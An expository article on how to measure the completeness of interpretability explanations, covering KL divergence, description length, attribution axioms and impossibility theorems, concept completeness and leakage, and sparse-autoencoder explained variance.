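# Measuring how completely an explanation accounts for a neural network

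## Explanations, residuals and the units they are measured in

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network by the computations inside it. These networks, mostly language models, learn their behaviour from data, so the people who train a network usually cannot say how it arrives at an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

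Explanations of real networks are partial and may cover only a single layer or a single task. Anyone who offers one therefore needs to say how much of the network it accounts for, but there is no agreed way to do so. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic extracted thousands of interpretable units from a small language model, and then called how much of the model these units account for "the question we're least able to answer". Someone who wants to conclude from an explanation that a network will not behave dangerously has to consider what the explanation leaves out.

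### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, whose heads copy information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which applies a nonlinear function at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every block takes its input from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The network uses the final sum to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers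 it computes along the way, called activations, change with each input, unlike the weights, which training fixes.

An explanation's residual is what remains after subtracting the explanation's prediction from the network's internal values or behavior. It is unrelated to the residual stream.

The neuron, a single coordinate of an MLP's activation vector, is an obvious unit for an explanation, but one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual account is the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers call these directions features. Not everyone thinks neurons are hopeless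 as units, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the contrary position in its title.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features. It is a small two-layer network that rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The d's are directions from a long learned list (the dictionary), the f's give the strength of each direction on this input, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. The L0 is the average number of f's above zero per token. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that this objective depends only on one layer's activations, not on the computations that produce or use them. A transcoder, which is a sparse dictionary that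 predicts an MLP block's output from its input, partly addresses this limitation.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. Researchers look for circuits mainly by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, its mean or its value on another input. For instance, they might take activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy, insert them into a run on the capital of France, and see which insertions change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Splicing similarly replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it and lets the rest of the network run. If the output probabilities barely change, the reconstruction has kept what the later layers use on those inputs.

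### Bits, nats and KL divergence

An event of probability p has a code length of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a code length of 1 bit and a one-in-eight event has a code length of 3 bits. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average code length of the tokens that actually came next in some text. Programmers normally compute it with the natural logarithm, which gives the loss in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. A loss of 2 nats per token is therefore about 2.89 bits per token, the loss of a model that gave each actual next token a probability of about 0.135.

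The phrase "code length" is literal. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses a model's probabilities to compress a text into a file about as long as the model's total loss on that text. For this reason, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) equates training a language model with training a compressor. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a whole output.

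Comparing an explanation with a network takes one more quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose that on some prompt the network gives three tokens the probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, while the explanation predicts ¼, ½ and ¼. Encoding tokens drawn from the network with the network's own probabilities takes ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits on average, which is the entropy of the network's distribution. Encoding them with the explanation's probabilities takes ½·2 + ¼·1 + ¼·2 = 1.75 bits, the cross-entropy. The KL divergence is the difference, the 0.25 extra bits (0.17 nats) needed because the explanation's probabilities are wrong. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions match, and generally changes if they are swapped.

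Cross-entropy loss compares the network's predictions with the text, whereas the KL divergence in this example compares the explanation's predictions with the network's. An explanation has to reproduce the network's mistakes too, so one that predicts the text better than the network does contains an error.

### An explanation as a prediction

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in tying understanding to compression. On this account, we understand a set of observations when we have something shorter from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. An explanation therefore always yields a prediction, and the residual is whatever it fails to predict. For an SAE, the residual is the activation vector minus its reconstruction. For next-token probabilities, the KL divergence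 measures the shortfall in bits.

It is less clear what the explanation should predict. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition with wrap-around, as on a clock) using a Fourier transform. The explanation "it adds, carries, and takes the remainder" would predict every output of this network correctly but be wrong about every intermediate step. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions, that explanation would have behavioural faithfulness, because its outputs match, but would lack explanatory faithfulness, which measures how closely an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated distribution of data. Behavioural faithfulness is the weaker property and is easier to test. But if an explanation has the wrong mechanism, its success on tested inputs is poor evidence that it will succeed on untested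 ones.

### Four choices behind "90% explained"

A claim that an explanation covers 90% of a network is meaningless unless its author specifies the quantity explained, the distribution of inputs, the baseline that counts as 0%, and the tolerance.

Bricken and colleagues had to choose what to measure. They could have asked what share of the layer's contribution to the loss they had made interpretable, how much of the model's behaviour they could understand, or what fraction of the "true features" they had found, if a definite set of these exists. They reported a figure for the first, 79% of the loss reduction that the layer provides. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites an SAE that explains 93% of the variance of one layer's activations in GPT-2, a small older OpenAI model. Nobody can tell from these two numbers which dictionary is better, because they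 are percentages of different things.

The choice of baseline can distort the result even more. For example, if a single activation has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1 over the chosen inputs, an "explanation" that always predicts 10 has a mean squared error of 1. A baseline that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 100 + 1 = 101. The explanation therefore accounts for 1 − 1/101, or about 99%, when measured against that baseline, but 0% when measured against one that always predicts the mean.

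Nearly all of these scores are averages, so they depend on the mix of text used to compute them. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. An explanation that got every Arabic token wrong and every other token right would score 99.87% on that text and zero on an Arabic newspaper. The choice of text also affects which features a dictionary contains. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had one. Their own definition of understanding extends to arbitrary inputs, and an average over a corpus cannot establish that an explanation holds for all of them.

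Tolerance is the largest error a prediction can have and still count as correct. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow it to apply to either the reconstruction error or the change in the network's loss, and then look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. In the three-token example, the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.3 bits but fails with 0.2 bits. It also fails if the criterion is to name the network's most likely token.

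### Charging for the explanation

Even with all four choices fixed, a score based only on the residual doesn't account for the length of the explanation. The solution is to add the number of bits needed to state the explanation to the number needed to state the residual. A longer explanation then improves the score only if it shortens the statement of the residual by more bits than it adds. Two existing measures, description length and total surprise, are versions of this sum.

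A toy case shows what goes wrong if we don't count the bits needed to state an explanation. A network has four on–off inputs and one on–off output, so there are 16 possible input combinations, and recording its outputs with no explanation takes 16 bits. One explanation is a lookup table that lists the output for every combination. Another is the rule "the output copies the third input", which takes 2 bits to state if sender and receiver have already agreed that the rule copies one of the four inputs. Suppose the rule is wrong for one combination. If we assign a probability of 15/16 to the rule holding, each correct case takes log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.09 bits to record and the exception takes 4, so recording where the rule holds and where it fails takes 5.4 bits in total.

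| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Lookup table | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| "Copies the third input" | 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 |

Measured by leftover bits alone, the table explains 100% of the network and the rule explains 66%. But the table is only a transcript of the behaviour, so it moves all 16 bits from one column to the other without reducing the total. The rule makes one mistake but cuts the total by more than half.

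A full table is impossible for a real language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of 128 tokens. Partial tables are possible, however. Sharkey and colleagues note that one can always reduce an SAE's error by making the dictionary larger and sparser, until it has one entry per data point. Such a dictionary has an L0 of 1, the best possible sparsity, and no error on the data it stores. Testing on fresh inputs only partly exposes pure memorisation, because a big enough dictionary can answer with the nearest stored example. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare these extreme solutions to nearest-neighbour lookup.

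Sometimes, though, a table is the right explanation, because the network has simply memorised a list of unrelated facts. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of networks, accepts a table in such cases if no other explanation has a lower total. An explanation with a low total may still be hard for a person to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

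### Which measures apply to which explanation

Dictionaries and circuits are not the only forms of explanation. Attribution methods divide an output among the inputs or components that caused it. Concept-based methods start with a list of human concepts and look for them in the activations. ARC discusses proofs, which guarantee a bound on a network's performance, and heuristic explanations, which give a best guess that can be revised when someone points out further structure. In the table below, "completeness" refers to a different test each time it appears.

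| Explanation | What it predicts | Measures that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | How an output divides among inputs or components | Completeness: whether the shares sum to the output |
| Set of concepts | The output, from the concepts alone | Completeness: how much accuracy the concepts preserve |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation vector | Explained variance and L0; loss recovered and KL divergence after splicing; description length |
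| Circuit | Behaviour on a chosen task | Faithfulness; completeness: whether ablation reveals parts the circuit omits |
| Replacement model built from transcoders | MLP outputs and next-token probabilities | Faithfulness; completeness of its attribution graph: how little passes through error terms |
| Heuristic explanation | How likely an observed regularity is | Total surprise |
| Proof | A bound on performance | Tightness of the bound; length of the proof |
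| Mechanistic estimate | Average behaviour, deduced from the network's structure | Error against the true average; computing cost |

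## Checking whether attributions add up and whether a set of concepts suffices

Attributions are complete if they add up to the network's output, and a set of concepts is complete if the concepts alone preserve the network's accuracy. An explanation can pass either check perfectly and still leave its user badly mistaken about the network.

### The completeness axiom

For a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by the value of its input gives a sensible attribution. In a deep network the closest thing to a coefficient is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the gradient fails with a network that has a single input:

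f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient at that point assigns the input no credit, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

The paper's method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the path from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image.

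attribution to input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x)

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half. The average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the entire change in the output. The same holds for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, by the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals:

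sum of all attributions = f(x) − f(x′)

This equation is the completeness axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues offer it as a sanity check that the attributions account comprehensively for the output. They think it matters most when someone uses the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

Integrated gradients satisfy the equation by construction, so a gap between its two sides comes from numerical approximation and does not measure how much of the network remains unexplained. In practice, a program approximates the exact average with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. If it used only three in the example, at x = 2/3, 4/3 and 2, the gradients would be 1, 0 and 0, and the attribution would be 0.67. More evaluations would close the gap of 0.33, but the user would learn nothing more about how the network works.

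*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where the gap is a poor indicator of whether a ranking of tokens is useful. The paper instead tests rankings by deleting or inserting tokens in order of attribution and measuring how the prediction changes. The attribution ranking beat random orderings on 91% of predictions when tokens were deleted and 78% when they were inserted.

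### Efficiency and relevance conservation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a network, imagine revealing its inputs one at a time and recording how much each reveal changes the expected output. An input's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this idea. In any single order the changes lead from the average output φ₀ to the actual output, so their averages do too:

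f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Game theorists call this property efficiency, and papers on SHAP often call it local accuracy.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the network's output and distributes relevance backwards, layer by layer. If an output of 6 came from two neurons that contributed 4 and 2, a simple rule gives them relevances of 4 and 2, then divides each neuron's relevance among its own inputs in the same way. *What is relevant in a text document?* states the conservation principle behind such rules: the relevances in every layer, including the input layer, sum to the network's score for the class in question. The total is the full score f(x), with no baseline subtracted.

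None of these sums is unique to one method. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that Saabas values, an older heuristic for decision trees, also add up to the difference between a tree's output and its average output, although they are not Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation can assign different attributions to two networks that compute exactly the same function, and conservation does not prevent this.

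### Many divisions with the same total

The function f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 1 at the point (1, 1), and the share of that output attributed to each input depends on the path taken from (0, 0). On the straight line, both inputs rise together. The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which averages ½, and the same goes for x₂, so each input gets ½. If x₁ instead rises to 1 before x₂ starts to rise, the output stays at 0 while x₁ changes, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

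| Route to (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Sum | f(x) − f(baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| From (0, 0), x₁ first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From (0, 0), x₂ first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line from (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies the axiom. The last two show the effect of the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ never changes, so its attribution must be zero. With a baseline of (−1, −1), the output starts and ends at 1, so there is no change to divide, and both inputs get zero even though raising either one by 0.1 at (1, 1) raises the output by 0.1.

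One can use further axioms to choose among the rows. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values, which would favour the first row. But the Shapley approach, which averages over the two stepwise routes, also has this symmetry property, and it can disagree with integrated gradients. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input all along the straight line, while the Shapley approach gives ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers "seems somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, adds that the uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients all fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

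Shapley values also depend on how one computes the expected output when some inputs are hidden. Suppose the network is f = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with both being 1 half the time and −1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values must sum to 1. If the calculation uses what the revealed input implies about the hidden one, either input determines the output, so each gets ½. If it draws hidden inputs independently of the revealed ones, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The second result describes what the network computes, while the first gives credit to x₂ even though the network ignores it. According to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of a zero depends entirely on this choice.

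Attribution methods have less room to differ when a network is close to linear. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that if a method is complete, gives zero to inputs the function never uses, and respects sums of functions, its attributions equal the gradient times (x − x′) plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the function, the remainder is at most proportional to the function's greatest curvature. For a linear function the remainder is therefore zero, and all such methods give the same attributions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau nevertheless drop completeness from their own framework because they consider it too restrictive.

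### The impossibility theorems

Most users of attributions want more than a correct total. A person refused a loan wants to know whether a higher reported income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both are questions about how the output would change if one input changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that attributions can be useless for answering such questions.

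Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone. A user sees only the attributions and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly accepts the second hypothesis, and specificity the probability that the user correctly keeps the first. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any decision rule,

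specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 50% on each, and always giving the same answer scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee better than what a user could get without looking at the model.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must vary within some interval, and the baseline must place some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and the usual attributions do recover the right answer for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for continuous inputs and say that the same proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few values.

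An example with a single input shows why the theorem is true. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with slope −1 and passes through 1 at x = 1. In both models f(1) − f(0) = 1, so every complete method assigns the input an attribution of 1. Yet raising the input increases the output of A and decreases the output of B. Because the attribution depends on the distant baseline, it does not determine how the output changes near x = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version, in which a model exists for every combination of local behaviour and attribution value.

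A positive attribution therefore does not mean that raising the input raises the output, and a zero attribution does not mean that the output ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

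These results describe worst cases, and networks trained on real data may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a calculation and a set of experiments. The calculation covers simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For baselines in a certain range, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the local slope for between a quarter and a half of these models. The experiments used ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets, and compared the attributions with the effect of varying the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. I think the image result deserves less weight than the tabular one.

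 Its features were single pixels, and people usually read image attributions by region.

For some questions, varying the input and watching the output is a dependable alternative. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm and detects over 90% of real effects, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate.

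*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the network might be computing. A SHAP explanation of a decision tree is uninformative if the tree may be of any depth, but becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients become informative when slopes and curvature are known to be small. To learn much from a function's attributions, a user therefore needs either to know that the function is fairly simple or to have an explanation that holds across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) uses SHAP values from many inputs to prove that one can safely drop a feature if its SHAP value is zero at every combination of values that the features can take individually,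 including combinations absent from the data.

Another way to avoid the theorem is to give up completeness. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores the components of a language model only relative to one another, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing and the sum of the scores has no meaning. The method is also not linear, and the theorem does not apply to it, but this does not prove that the method works.

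### A completeness score for concepts

Concept-based methods explain a network's behaviour over a whole dataset rather than one output at a time. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a score for how much of that behaviour a set of concepts can account for, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They split the network at a chosen layer and treat each concept as a direction in that layer's activation space. An input's concept scores measure how far its activations point in each direction, with small values set to zero. A separate small network, the readout, learns to reconstruct the activations from these scores, and the upper part of the original network then runs on the reconstructed activations.

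completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

The accuracy from concepts is the highest accuracy that any readout can achieve using only the concepts. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so chance accuracy is 10%, and the network is right 90% of the time. If the best readout using only the concepts is right 82% of the time, the completeness score is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 72/80 = 90%.

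Accuracy in this formula means agreement with the true labels, not with the network. If the network and the concept version are each right 90% of the time but never err on the same input, they disagree on 20% of inputs and the score is still 100%. This makes the score a poor guide for someone who wants to understand the network's mistakes. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) analyses a two-class version that uses the network's own prediction as the target. With a single on–off concept, the best readout gives the network's more common prediction for each setting. If the concept is on for half the inputs, and the network predicts "yes" for 90% of those and "no" for 60% of the rest, the readout matches the network 75% of the time.

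Completeness can also rise all at once, when the last concept is added. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that outputs whether an odd number of its m on–off inputs are on. Knowing any m − 1 of the inputs still leaves the answer at 50:50, so they score 0%, and adding the last one raises the score to 100%. A low score therefore does not show that the concepts found so far are irrelevant.

Yeh and colleagues divide the score among concepts using ConceptSHAP, the Shapley calculation with completeness as the payoff. In the odd-number example, every concept gets 1/m. The values should always sum to the completeness of the full set, by the efficiency property of Shapley values.

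The first experiment used synthetic images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Users who were shown image patches matching each discovered concept identified all five relevant shapes, compared with averages of 2.75 to 3.9 for the competing methods. On a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method found 53 distinct concepts and reached higher completeness than the alternatives. The higher completeness is less impressive because the method trains its concepts to maximise it.

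The third experiment used a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy. Four concepts, two made up mostly of negative phrases and two mostly of positive ones, had a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 50%, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% from the concepts alone. The published ConceptSHAP values are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which sum to 0.90, although the efficiency property requires a sum of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues also appended phrases typical of one concept to the test reviews, which moved the average prediction from 0.516 to between 0.103 and 0.678, depending on the concept. This is better evidence than the completeness score that the network responds to such phrases, because a readout can use information that the network itself does not.

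### Flexible readouts and leaking concepts

Yeh and colleagues used a readout with 500 hidden units, trained on the labels. The more flexible the readout, the less high completeness depends on what the concepts mean. In the ten-class example, suppose the only concept is "round". If its score can only be on or off, the readout can give only two different answers and gets at most two classes right, so accuracy is at most 20% and completeness at most 12.5%. But if the score is a continuous number that happens to take a different value for each class the network predicts, a flexible readout can recover every prediction, and completeness is 100%.

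Adding concepts can also raise the score, even if the concepts are meaningless. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) restates the score without the step that sets small values to zero. In that version, if a layer has 512 dimensions, a linear readout can reconstruct the activations exactly from any 512 linearly independent directions, so even random directions would score 100%. A high score for named concepts therefore needs to be compared with the score for an equal number of random directions, using the same readout.

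Leakage is information in a concept's score that does not belong to the concept. Most research on it concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then predict the label from them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict "male". Such leakage does not lower the model's accuracy, so ordinary testing does not detect it. The paper measures leakage by training two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concept annotations and the other from the model's concept scores. It counts any advantage of the second over the first as leakage.

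Other measures use mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a concept score carrying more information about the label than the true concept does. An on-or-off concept such as "round" can carry at most 1 bit about the label. If its score identifies one of ten equally likely classes, the score carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so at least 2.3 bits have leaked. Estimating mutual information for a real network again requires a trained classifier. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

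*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on the distinction between sufficient and minimal representations, which explains why completeness cannot detect leakage. A representation is sufficient for a variable if it keeps all the information about that variable, and minimal if it keeps no other information. The completeness score tests whether concept scores are sufficient for the label. Leakage means that the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts, so they are not minimal with respect to the concepts, and this extra information raises the completeness score.

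A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures, with one training run each. Task leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two variants with richer concept representations, and only 0.002 for a fourth design, ECBM. ECBM's leakage was low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so there was little reason for label information to end up in them.

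The most direct remedy for leakage is a hard bottleneck, which rounds every concept to on or off before the model predicts the label. Rounding removes the extra digits in which a concept's score could encode information about something else, such as a basketball team, though a concept can still switch on for the wrong reasons. Rounding also makes explanations longer, because telling ten classes apart takes at least four on–off concepts, whereas a single leaking score was enough.

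## Measuring the error left in reconstructed activations

A completeness score for concepts depends only on how many labels are predicted correctly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a stricter target, because it is trained to reconstruct every coordinate of a layer's activation vectors. The usual score is explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces.

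### Computing the score

The calculation has five steps.

1. Run the network on text outside the SAE's training set and record the activation vector x at every token.
2. Compute the mean vector x̄ and each token's squared distance from it, ‖x − x̄‖², which is the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates.
3. Pass each x through the SAE to get a reconstruction x̂.
4. Record each token's squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², and the number of features active on it.
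5. Add up the squared errors and the squared distances over all tokens, then divide.

FVU = (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

explained variance = 1 − FVU

FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, and L0 is the average number of active features per input. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, holds out 10% of its text for evaluation and also uses a baseline that always predicts the mean. An SAE that does worse than this baseline gets a negative score.

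The pooled FVU can be low even when the SAE reconstructs some tokens badly. Suppose two tokens lie at squared distances of 1,000 and 10 from the mean, and the SAE leaves squared errors of 10 and 5. The pooled FVU is 15/1,010, or 1.5%. The tokens' individual FVUs are 1% and 50%, which average 25.5%. The pooled figure is much lower because it weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, while the average counts both tokens equally. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its measures as well as their means, which makes a tail of bad values easier to spot.

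Papers also use different formulas under the same name. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the pooled formula above. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead sum the error's variance over all coordinates and divide by the summed variance of the activations. Variance ignores the mean, so a constant error doesn't lower the score. If an activation has a variance of 1 and its reconstruction is always 2 too high, the pooled formula gives 1 − 4/1 = −300%, while the other gives 1 − 0/1 = 100%. Training the SAE's constant vector b should remove most such offsets on text like the training data, but they can reappear on other kinds of text.

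### High variance and high importance

Squared error gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that matter most to the network. Consider a layer with two perpendicular directions, with variances of 99 and 1. A dictionary that reproduces the first exactly and omits the second leaves an error of 1 out of 100, so its explained variance is 99%. If the network's output depends only on the second direction, this dictionary has lost everything relevant to the output. A dictionary that reproduced only the second direction would score 1% and preserve the output perfectly. Scoring each direction separately and averaging would give both dictionaries 50%. To find out which dictionary preserves the output, researchers have to replace the layer's activations with the reconstructions and measure the output.

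Real layers can be even more lopsided. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models and found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is massive activations, very large values that appear in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often regardless of the text. The SAEs for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

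total FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

In the example with variances of 99 and 1, the total FVU is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction, so leaving a third of that variance unexplained added 0.04 percentage points to the total FVU.

The dominant direction matters because language models use it to produce attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from many heads regardless of their content. But a single number per token is enough to reproduce the activation's component along this direction, so reproducing it accurately is little evidence that the rest of the activation has been reconstructed well.

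The score can therefore depend heavily on how an evaluator treats very large activations. These often occur at the first token of each text, and dropping that token cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Rescaling each token's activation also helps. For a GPT-2 dictionary from OpenAI, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units, but only 1.03 times after rescaling. The median ratio was 98.8 for Qwen Scope, a public collection of dictionaries, and fell to about 1.03 once they removed the 0.8% of activations with the most extreme lengths. The median ratio was 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2, and at most 1.05 for the older Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, so the usual score is only slightly inflated for those two.

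Two SAEs with the same score may also contain different features. A single feature can reproduce the dominant direction, but so can several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active on a token but does not penalize the second arrangement. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 SAE features by how much removing them raised the loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. To address this, they remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This made the top features far more reproducible and reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models.

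### The sparsity–reconstruction trade-off

Each additional active feature gives an SAE another direction for reducing its error, so explained variance normally rises with L0. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the residual for one of Google's Gemma 3 models falls from 0.277 with 32 active features to 0.234 with 64 and 0.201 with 128. Dictionary size can matter much less. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to vectors that summarise Earth-observation data, increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 features at an L0 of 16 changes explained variance by less than one percentage point.

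Researchers therefore plot explained variance against L0 and prefer the SAE with the higher curve. (Combining the two into one number requires a penalty for each active feature, which description length supplies in bits.) This rule can fail at a low L0, where the SAE with better reconstruction can have worse features. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Both are present on 80% of tokens, and only A is present on the rest. If an SAE can use just one feature per token, a dictionary of A and B must omit one of them on 80% of tokens, which gives a mean squared error of 0.8. A dictionary of A and "A plus B" makes no error but has no feature for B.

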